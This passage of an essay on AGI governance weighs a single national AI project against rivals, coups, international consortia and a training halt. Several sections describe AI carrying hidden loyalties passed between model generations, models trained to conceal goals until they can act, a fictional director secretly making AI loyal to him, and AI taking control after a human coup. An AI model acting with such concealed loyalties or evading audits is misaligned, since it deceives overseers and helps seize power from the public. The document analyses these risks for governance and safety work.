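Readers of Davidson and Hadshar challenged them most strongly on this last point. One compared each attempt at AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are disastrous, so more projects mean more draws. As in the unilateralist's curse, the danger grows with each additional project, but here it grows even if all the developers share the same judgment. The commenter also thought that a good draw could not make up for a bad one, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it.

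Davidson answered that one responsible laboratory might save the rest by finding a reliable way to make AI safe, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power. He preferred five projects, two of which had solved the problem, to one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter replied that a company would have to hand valuable secrets to its competitors, and had seen little sign of that happening. Davidson conceded that the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. In that case, having several projects would be an advantage only while their mistakes were survivable.

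Another exchange concerned theft. Suppose that a hacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from a single national project. With three projects, the hacker has to divide the effort, so the chance against each one might fall to 33 percent. But the chance of at least one theft would be

1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 0.70.

For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance of theft from each would have to fall to about 21 percent. The original note's defense was that security only has to be good enough, and that the government could probably give two to five projects close to the highest level of protection. If it protected all three projects in the same way, their chances of theft would not be independent, and 70 percent would overstate the chance of at least one theft. But a single flaw might then expose all three.

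One reader objected that Davidson and Hadshar seemed to compare the two arrangements on the same date, when a national project might have more capable AI and so be a more attractive target. At the same level of capability, the weights would be equally worth stealing, and the national project would probably guard them better. The reply was that Beijing would learn from the merger itself how much Washington thought was at stake. That is plausible, but it matters less if Beijing already thinks the stakes are that high, and perhaps less still if the merger's stated purpose is safety rather than victory.

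Several commenters doubted that a national project would be fast. In a comment on *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Xavier O'Rourke argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, training data, code and promotions. He thought a single project would probably make these decisions less well than the best of several competitors would, even with the same number of chips. Hadshar tentatively agreed, though she said a large enough gain in computing power might change her mind. An advocate of racing would see slower progress as a serious drawback, but another commenter thought it was the most important consideration, presumably as a benefit.

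Commenters also noted that a single project is easier to stop than many, because fewer people have to be persuaded, and its researchers could halt everything while they investigated a warning sign. The authors' side accepted this. But a single project also lets one person refuse to stop, and another reader expected President Trump to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

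Davidson apparently also wrote a later message in the discussion about the urn, saying that two projects were probably better than one, and probably better than six. By then he had become more worried about racing. This position is more moderate than opposition to centralization suggests, and it would allow a good deal of merging.

### How a few people could take control

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe what could go wrong when power is this concentrated. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, well beyond the systems that existed when they wrote. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, but they think the most plausible usurper would start with a much more modest aim.

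One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. In a military crisis, a president might insist that robots replacing soldiers obey him as commander in chief, and the developers might train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority. Some of those robots would then carry out an illegal order. This could happen without anyone planning it, because leaders do have legitimate authority, laws and orders sometimes conflict, and it is difficult to specify in advance what a machine should do during a constitutional dispute.

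AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for somebody else. Once AI systems do most AI research, a loyalty hidden in one generation could pass to the next, and eventually into weapons. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but Davidson and colleagues describe the deception possible in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. They worry that auditors may fall behind because they have weaker AI than the project or too little access to it.

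In the remaining case, a few people keep the best AI for themselves. To illustrate the scale, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies, each doing roughly the work of a person who never slept.

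Even a short period of exclusive access could matter. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the four months after AI research becomes fully automatic, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. This is one researcher's guess, but if it is roughly right, an official who kept a new model secret for four months would have a lead comparable to ChatGPT's over GPT-2.

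None of this requires a government project. Davidson and colleagues consider the heads of AI companies the people most likely to plant a hidden loyalty. But they think a single project makes every route easier. No outsider would know enough to audit its systems. The army and the civil service would have to get all their AI from one supplier, so a loyalty hidden there would be in all of it, whereas AI systems from several competitors could monitor one another.

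In a fictional scenario that illustrates the danger, the US government gathers all frontier AI development under one director, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he secretly makes everything the project builds loyal to him. Rigorous security testing does not detect this. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House. The director believes throughout that he is preventing something worse, the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky warns against in his injunctions.

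### Why it matters that people can refuse

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and this has limited what they could do. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, resign, strike or tell a journalist. A leader who expects this may not give the order.

Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals had shown the public that something was badly wrong, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. Nixon resigned ten months later. If software had drafted and delivered the dismissal, he would not have needed any of the three officials.

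A usurper would not have to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small forces succeed when the rest of the army stays in its barracks. In Gabon, another of their examples, 150 soldiers deposed the president, but French troops intervened and restored him within days. No foreign army could reverse a coup by a usurper who held a decisive strategic advantage.

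AI might be better than people at refusing criminal orders. Human soldiers have obeyed many of them, and developers could train military AI to reject them every time. Davidson and colleagues want this, and suggest a possible rule that autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens. But an AI system often knows less about a situation than an officer at the scene, so a leader could deceive it more easily. Whoever controls the training could also remove the refusals. And copies of one model would tend to obey or refuse an outrageous order together, whereas a human army usually splits because its members differ.

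A leader who used AI in this way would also be taking a risk, because he would have to trust it with weapons and hacking tools while dismissing the people who might have noticed that it had aims of its own. So a human coup might make it easier for AI to take control.

### Power that nobody abuses

One objection to a single dominant project applies even if its leaders behave well. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's will. A project that could overrule every company, country and citizen would put them all in a similar position. It might make them richer and safer, but they would keep these benefits only for as long as the project allowed. An international coalition would be better than one company or one country, but it would also need public support and public oversight.

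On this view, it matters how someone gains power over others. People can still refuse someone who wins them over by argument or grows rich by selling them things they want, but they can't refuse a project that suddenly becomes stronger than everyone else.

Good behavior might not last either. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others of similar power, who can vote against them, refuse to deal with them or tell them they are wrong. Someone who no longer needs anyone loses that check. Yudkowsky warned about the motives of people who seek power, but this warning would apply even to someone who began with good motives and never wanted the job. An organization with so much power would also attract power-seekers.

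These points do not settle whether to build the project, because the alternatives might be worse. Every working state is far stronger than its individual citizens, and Pettit accepts state power that citizens can effectively control. His argument is therefore weaker against an accountable government's power at home than against its power over foreigners, who have no control over it. Splitting the work among three projects would help somewhat, unless the three colluded. Officials who do go ahead will probably be more careful if they see the project as a serious wrong they must justify than if they see only its benefits.

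### The Manhattan Project as a test of old institutions

Aschenbrenner expects the institutions that have restrained the American military for two centuries to restrain a superintelligence project too. The Manhattan Project, which he and the Commission both take as a model, is a fair test of that expectation and gives reason to doubt it.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, an enormous sum at the time. In 1944 the War Department told a handful of congressional leaders from both parties what the money was for, and they helped get the funding through Congress without debate, while their colleagues remained unaware of its purpose. Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee investigating waste in war spending. When his investigators became curious about a huge plant in Washington State in 1943, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. He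 received his first full briefing thirteen days after becoming president, less than four months before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima.

This happened without anyone having to defy Congress or the courts. The people whose job was to ask questions agreed to Stimson's request not to, because they trusted him and the country was at war. An official running an AGI project during a race with China could make the same request for a similar reason.

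The institutions did recover in 1946, when Congress transferred atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and set up a joint congressional committee to oversee it. This helps Aschenbrenner's case only if a similar recovery would still be possible after an AGI project had succeeded. The Army's few bombs were useless for governing the United States, and it needed Congress to pay its soldiers, whereas the controllers of a superintelligence might need very little from Congress.

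Such a project would also be harder to hide today. Everyone Harris and Harris spoke to about this agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much electricity to conceal from adversaries. Congress would presumably notice it too, but legislators could know where the data center is without knowing how capable its AI has become or whose orders it follows.

### Private power and designs for oversight

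Leaving AGI to companies carries these dangers too. Harris and Harris write that superintelligence would concentrate power in a private laboratory as much as in a national project. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the function of the company's new board was "to pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed. Once AI agents do the research, a few people, or even one, might control a laboratory's most advanced work. The advantage of private development is that the government can still intervene, but only if officials find out in time and the laboratory is not yet strong enough to resist them.

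The brothers warn that even under a government project, a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want checks in place before the AI is powerful. Under their proposal, overseers would talk directly and constantly to the researchers instead of relying on what managers tell them. Researchers would have a duty to report problems, and legal protection when they did. If an AI became persuasive enough, no member of the project could consult it alone. The government would supervise security, control and the chain of command, probably through the Department of Energy, while companies did much of the technical work.

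They leave some of the hardest questions to the project's designers, including how many people must independently approve a major decision and which decisions count as major. They say this is because checks take time, which a project in a race does not have, and because secrecy requires the group in control to stay small.

Davidson and colleagues would rather avoid a single project unless other dangers make it necessary. If there is one, they want courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries to oversee it. They also want to prevent any one person from commanding enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Different officers would command different groups of weapons, or a large group would act only on orders that several people had approved. The weapons would come from several suppliers using AI from different developers, and would have an off switch that did not depend on the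 AI's judgment. A single national project would make it impossible to use different developers, at least for American frontier models.

Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm the project's leaders. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the legislature might have to approve removals as well as appointments. Confirmation can keep an obviously unfit person out, but it gives the Senate no say over what a director does afterward. Requiring approval for removals would protect a director who refused an improper order. In the United States, however, such a requirement would probably be unconstitutional, because in 1926 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss a postmaster.

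Congress would still control the project's funding, which may be its best means of influencing it. Harris and Harris recommend funds that do not expire at the end of the fiscal year, so that budget disputes cannot freeze the project. They acknowledge that Congress gives up some of its power when it provides such funding. There is good reason to fund an urgent project this way, but Congress would lose an annual opportunity to demand answers.

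Dividing command among several people helps only if one superior cannot replace them all. When Nixon ordered the Watergate special prosecutor fired in 1973, two Justice Department officials refused and left office, but the third carried out the order. The people sharing command would also need separate sources of information, which they would lack if they all relied on the project's AI for advice.

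Outside audit faces a similar difficulty, because auditors need AI nearly as good as the project's own to detect a hidden loyalty. To provide it, Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting the national project to the main training and the safety tests, and requiring it to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. For an industry with several developers, they propose requiring a leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. Either rule would leave some capable people outside, but selling weights would also put copies in more places where they could be stolen, and preventing theft was a large part of the reason for a national project. A government that gave security absolute priority would probably reject the measures that do most to prevent a coup.

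Davidson and Hadshar ask what would concretely stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough. Davidson and colleagues give a partial answer in later work on coups. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but think that some of them would be beyond any one person's power to remove, and that a leader who never saw a clear opportunity for a coup might never attempt one. The safeguards work best early, while the project still depends on Congress for money and on human researchers who can leave. If Congress funded the project first and set the rules later, it would be trying to impose them on an organization that depended less and less on its consent.

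## The view that only shared authority would be legitimate

Even if Congress wrote good rules in time, it would answer only to Americans, and most of the people a superintelligence could endanger or dominate live elsewhere. Some writers conclude that neither a laboratory nor a single state should hold such power. Some of them want several governments to build AGI together and share control of it, while others want governments to agree that nobody builds superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

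### How a project could become a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* starts from the possibility that the first AGI project becomes the world's government without anyone planning it. Whoever builds AGI must decide what rules and values it will follow. The obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say whenever those rules are unclear or need changing. The board would then control the first AGI and the later systems that the AGI helps build. After a large intelligence explosion, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Nobody could then force the board to give its power back, though it could still choose to.

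An AGI project is more likely to become a world government if the intelligence explosion is fast and long, and if the project can manage it without outside suppliers. A company is the least likely to become one, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. A single government is harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the model weights. A consortium that included the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest to stop. This is the kind of project Forethought prefers, and it is also the most likely to end up governing everyone, which makes its internal rules unusually important.

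Forethought argues that the prospect of world government makes six features more desirable:

- Governments lead the project, not a company.
- Several governments take part, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
- The members are democracies.
- The arrangement is explicitly temporary, because people will be better at designing a permanent one after more thought and with AI's help.
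- Each country's voting weight is fixed in advance. Otherwise a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.
- Countries outside the project receive major benefits and credible assurances that it will not violate their sovereignty.

The voting rule has a cost that Forethought admits. Weights that match population when members sign the treaty could become badly disproportionate later.

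Forethought claims only that these features become more attractive if a project might turn into a world government. It does not recommend them all things considered, and it leaves out other considerations, such as whether a coalition would be too slow. The argument is also much weaker if competitors catch up quickly or AI progress runs into bottlenecks.

### A satellite consortium as the model

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these ideas into a draft treaty. The treaty is based on Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more companies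 to develop AGI. Members would need the project's permission to train any other model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries in good standing would share another 10 percent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. The introduction to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this is deliberate, because the United States is more likely to accept the plan, and the project is less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy, if other countries have influence over only a few decisions.

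Those few decisions include what limits to place on the AI's values, when to deploy it, and which outside countries are in good standing. Each would require two thirds of the vote and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. That means six of the nine founders, so any four could block a major decision.

The two-thirds vote might be a weaker check. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes. If the treaty counted only voting equity, the American share would be 52 ÷ 77, or about 67.5 percent. The United States could then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, and the only remaining check would be the required number of founders.

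Because an American government might ignore a vote, the plan adds physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders. These measures are more reassuring than a voting rule, but the weights must be usable while the AI is running, and half of the chips would be on American soil. A government willing to break the treaty might copy the weights during use or disconnect the switches.

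Intelsat gives some reason for optimism. Under its interim agreements of 1964, the American company Comsat held about 61 percent. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any one member's vote at 40 percent, so the United States did give up control. However, the Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. The world could tolerate two satellite networks, but much of the purpose of an AGI consortium is to prevent a second project. Under the draft treaty, the members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States might have much less reason to compromise than it had over satellites.

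Two other papers in the series propose less sweeping measures. In one, the international project would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether developers could separate the two kinds. The other proposes that when AI crosses an agreed threshold, the United States should pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time, given that the San Francisco conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 lasted two months even though its delegates began with a draft the great powers had prepared.

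### Democracies or everyone

Forethought gives three main reasons for limiting control to democracies. The first is that the United States would have to give up too much power to a global body, and might go ahead alone if reformers insisted on one.

The second is that most of the benefit comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one ruler to 100 million citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 10⁸, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This reasoning is sensible for the variety of moral views in a project, because the billionth person probably adds fewer new ideas than the thousandth, but it is a poor way to think about fairness. The nine proposed founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9 percent of humanity, so more than 7 billion people would live under decisions in which their governments had little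 or no part.

The third reason, which Forethought considers the most controversial, is that global control might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, 31 percent did, which is much lower but still a substantial minority. The survey measured opinions about domestic government, which might not predict how these countries' governments would vote in an international body.

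The strongest objection to a democratic coalition is that it would still coerce everyone else. An outside country that trained a large model without permission would lose its good standing and with it all AI-related trade. Project members would decide whether it had broken the rules. Its protection against invasion or subversion would be a promise from the very project it had reason to fear. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one nation from deciding everything.

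The plan is still fairer to outsiders than Aschenbrenner's. It would offer them terms before anyone had won and invite China to join as a non-founding member. Taiwan would not be a founder either, partly to make Chinese membership more likely. But even if China bought all the available 23 percent, it would still lack the third of the vote needed to block a major decision.

Forethought judges the feasibility of its plan largely by what Washington would accept, but a plan that Washington accepts is still not feasible if Beijing tries to sabotage it. Forethought acknowledges that a project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China and so to avoid racing or conflict. However, China could use its Security Council veto to obstruct such a project. The choice depends on whether American refusal or Chinese resistance would be harder to overcome. Forethought explains the first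 problem well but spends less time on the second.

### The Quebec Agreement

The plan also assumes that America's allies can rely on its promises. The closest precedent is the Quebec Agreement, which Aschenbrenner takes as a model for his alliance. Churchill and Roosevelt signed it on August 19, 1943, to avoid duplicating work on the atomic bomb (International Churchill Society, 2023). The agreement barred the two countries from using the bomb against each other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it against third parties or to give others information about it. Because the United States was paying much more, Britain let the president set the terms for any postwar industrial benefits.

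The consent clause was used only once, in July 1945, when British representatives agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan about a month before Hiroshima. The British government did not seriously question the decision, so nobody learned whether a refusal would have stopped the bombing.

The promise to share information soon broke down. According to State Department records, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. When Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials did not have an authenticated copy, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a new promise of "full and effective co-operation". By April 1946 the three governments were arguing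 over what those words meant. According to State Department correspondence from that month, Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, urged his Canadian counterpart to take a strong position on this, without success.

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, prohibited the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country, including Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Most legislators didn't know about the secret wartime agreements with Britain. When a few senior senators learned in 1947 that the United States had agreed not to use atomic weapons without British consent, they were appalled. Britain gave up this veto in January 1948 in return for limited technical cooperation.

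A treaty approved by the Senate would avoid part of this problem, because Congress could no longer break the promise unknowingly. Congress could still break it deliberately, since a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. The senators' reaction in 1947 suggests that a foreign veto over a powerful weapon would be an obvious target for such a statute.

Allies could also lose their leverage as the project advances. The United States needed British scientists much less once the atomic bomb worked. Forethought suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold equipment if the United States acted alone. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. That threat would work well at first, but it would weaken if the project had enough chips or its AI found another way to make them. Britain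 regained extensive nuclear cooperation only in 1958, twelve years after losing it, and only after testing its own hydrogen bomb. Allies of an AGI project might not have that long to build an alternative.

### An agreement that nobody builds

Under an agreed halt, states would not have to trust one another with a superintelligence, because none would have one. The most detailed proposal comes from governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify this, and that people more concerned about unemployment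 or war might also support a halt.

They think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and an agreement between only the United States and China might gain a couple of years. The coalition would therefore recruit as many other countries as it could, and deny AI chips to those that refused.

The agreement would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

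| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The agreement would limit the training of new models to about 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and espionage. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so they could reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the monitored chips, and would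 check that developers used only approved training methods.

Controlling chips would not be enough, because algorithms are also improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit some AI research and verify the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

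They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computers. They reply that superintelligence built in the usual way might leave one to ten people in control of it, which would be a much greater danger to freedom. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, the surveillance would do real harm while the danger it prevented was still remote.

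Authority over the halt would also be narrowly shared, since the executive council governing it would initially include only the United States and China. Abecassis, one of the paper's authors, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals facing a common threat. Other countries might see it as two great powers telling everyone else what to do. But the two powers would be stopping their own programs too, which a national project that suppressed its rivals would not do. The authors suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be a globally monitored development project, so a halt might eventually lead to shared development.

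### The temptation to break out

Aschenbrenner's main objection to treaties, that a short head start makes cheating too tempting, applies directly to this plan. Inspections help against secret violations, but they cannot stop a government from expelling the inspectors and starting a large training run. Scher and colleagues recognize that if the chips still exist, a violator could reach superintelligence before anyone could intervene. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues keep the chips so that people can go on using current AI, and say they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce it would be enough.

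That may be too optimistic. Suppose a government seized a data center with 100,000 H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together they could complete a run a hundred times larger than the upper limit in about 12 days. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require, and after years without research the government might make slow progress. But sanctions usually take months to work. If the first run were dangerous enough, other countries would have to consider sabotage or bombing almost immediately, possibly against a nuclear power.

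How tempting it is to cheat on a halt also depends on what a government believes about the danger. Aschenbrenner assumes that a government that cheats might end up with a superintelligence it can control. Scher and colleagues think it would more likely create one that kills everyone, including the government's own leaders. A government that agreed with them would have little reason to cheat. A government that thought the danger was small might cheat, or fear that its rival would. A halt therefore requires the main powers to agree that the danger is serious and to have a way to check one another's chips.

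The authors admit that this agreement does not exist. Their team at MIRI proposed in an earlier research agenda, *AI governance to avoid extinction*, that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, and call the halt later. The 2025 proposal also has an early stage of transparency and confidence-building measures. Waiting makes a halt harder to enforce, because the number of chips to find keeps growing. If somebody trains a system that can substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would require more invasive inspections.

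### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the United States and China have agreed mainly to talk. They held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The Chinese account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline* describes talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

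The incident channel is the most practical part. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said one likely use would be reporting an AI agent that had broken into computer systems in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to disclose. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out a slightly broader agenda. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

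Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second promise is narrower, and might allow an AI to choose targets once a person had approved an operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments had not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House put that in writing.

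According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Neither leader has proposed a limit on training or a joint project. Three days before they met, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

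As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries could support. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they must also decide what happens to their tariff truce.

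## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

How much Washington or Beijing would risk by accepting limits on AI depends on whether a lead would be decisive, as Aschenbrenner's argument assumes. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires only the ability to dominate. The blogger Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, would also require a plausible political will to use it. A terrorist group might release a disease that killed 99 percent of humanity and spared its own members, but a democratic government would not, so the disease would give that government little power over anyone. It is clearer to keep ability and willingness apart, because a later president may do what the present one would refuse to do. Both matter to whether a lead ends in dominance, which requires four things:

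- The lead lasts until its holder can use it.
- The holder quickly turns it into weapons and industry.
- The weapons defeat nuclear retaliation.
- The holder knows that it has these powers and is willing to use them.

If each of these steps had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance of all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. They are not independent, since an AI that could redesign missile defense in a year would probably also run factories well and guard its own secrets. Still, a person can find every step plausible and reasonably doubt the conclusion.

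### How much military progress a lead buys

If AI makes military research *s* times as fast, a leader who is *L* years ahead gains about

G = s × L

years of ordinary progress. Tenfold speed turns a lead of two to three years into the Gulf War's 20 to 30, but it turns four months into only 40 months. The F-35 fighter took almost 14 years to go from its development contract to its first operational squadron, so 40 months is about a quarter of one such program.

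The country behind also does research during those four months. If the two countries start level and the follower works at the ordinary speed, the gap after four months is 36 months. The gap grows only while the follower is slower, so if the follower then gets equally good AI, the gap stops growing and never comes near 20 years.

Testing limits the leader as well. In a second post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale points out that even an infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up weapons development once it had to wait for people to run experiments. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI cannot shorten a share *b* of the work, and does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

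1 ÷ (b + (1 − b)/s).

Suppose that AI does everything in a program except testing and construction ten times as fast. If testing and construction take up a fifth of the work, the program runs 3.6 times as fast. If they take up half, it runs only 1.8 times as fast, and even if the rest took no time, the program would only double its speed.

The table gives the time a leader would need to open a Gulf War gap, starting level with its rival.

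| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Years to a 20-year gap | Years to a 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times ordinary | Ordinary | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 times ordinary | 5 times ordinary | 4 | 6 |
| 10 times ordinary | 8 times ordinary | 10 | 15 |
| 3.6 times ordinary (a fifth of the work is fixed) | Ordinary | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| 1.8 times ordinary (half is fixed) | Ordinary | 24 | 37 |

Slow manufacturing, by contrast, delays the leader's military advantage. If both countries need three years to build what their laboratories design, the gap between their armies will eventually be as large as it would have been without the delay, but the follower can use those three years to steal designs or prepare defenses.

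*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), uses a tenfold speedup in science only as an illustration, and nobody knows whether that figure is right. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, a century of progress would arrive by 2040. When the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deployed, science would already be 50 years beyond what its designers expected at the end of its life. But Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They contrast Microsoft's aim of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories.

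Armed forces also have to learn to use the AI that laboratories develop. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well the armed forces absorb it.

Technology alone may have achieved less in the Gulf War than the outcome suggests. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's losses were so low because it used advanced weapons against badly trained troops who made serious mistakes. US Marines who fought in older tanks without thermal sights also had very low losses. The victory was also limited. Saddam Hussein remained in power for another twelve years, and when the United States overthrew him, its technology did not enable it to govern Iraq.

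Hacking could partly avoid these limits, because a cyberweapon needs no factory and its makers can test much of it on copies of ordinary software. This is the strongest argument that a lead of months could matter a great deal. The attacker would still have trouble testing the weapon against military networks they could not see or copy, and might have only one chance to use it.

### How far behind China is

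Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Every leading model on that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some were private, so developers could not have trained on those questions. CAISI is an agency of one of the two competitors, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

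An average also hides large differences between fields. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 percent for the leading American model. On difficult hacking problems, the scores were 32 and 71 percent. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported a similar result for a newer Chinese model, which scored 32.2 percent when the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. If hacking is the quickest way to turn an AI lead into military power, the American advantage is largest in the field where it would matter soonest.

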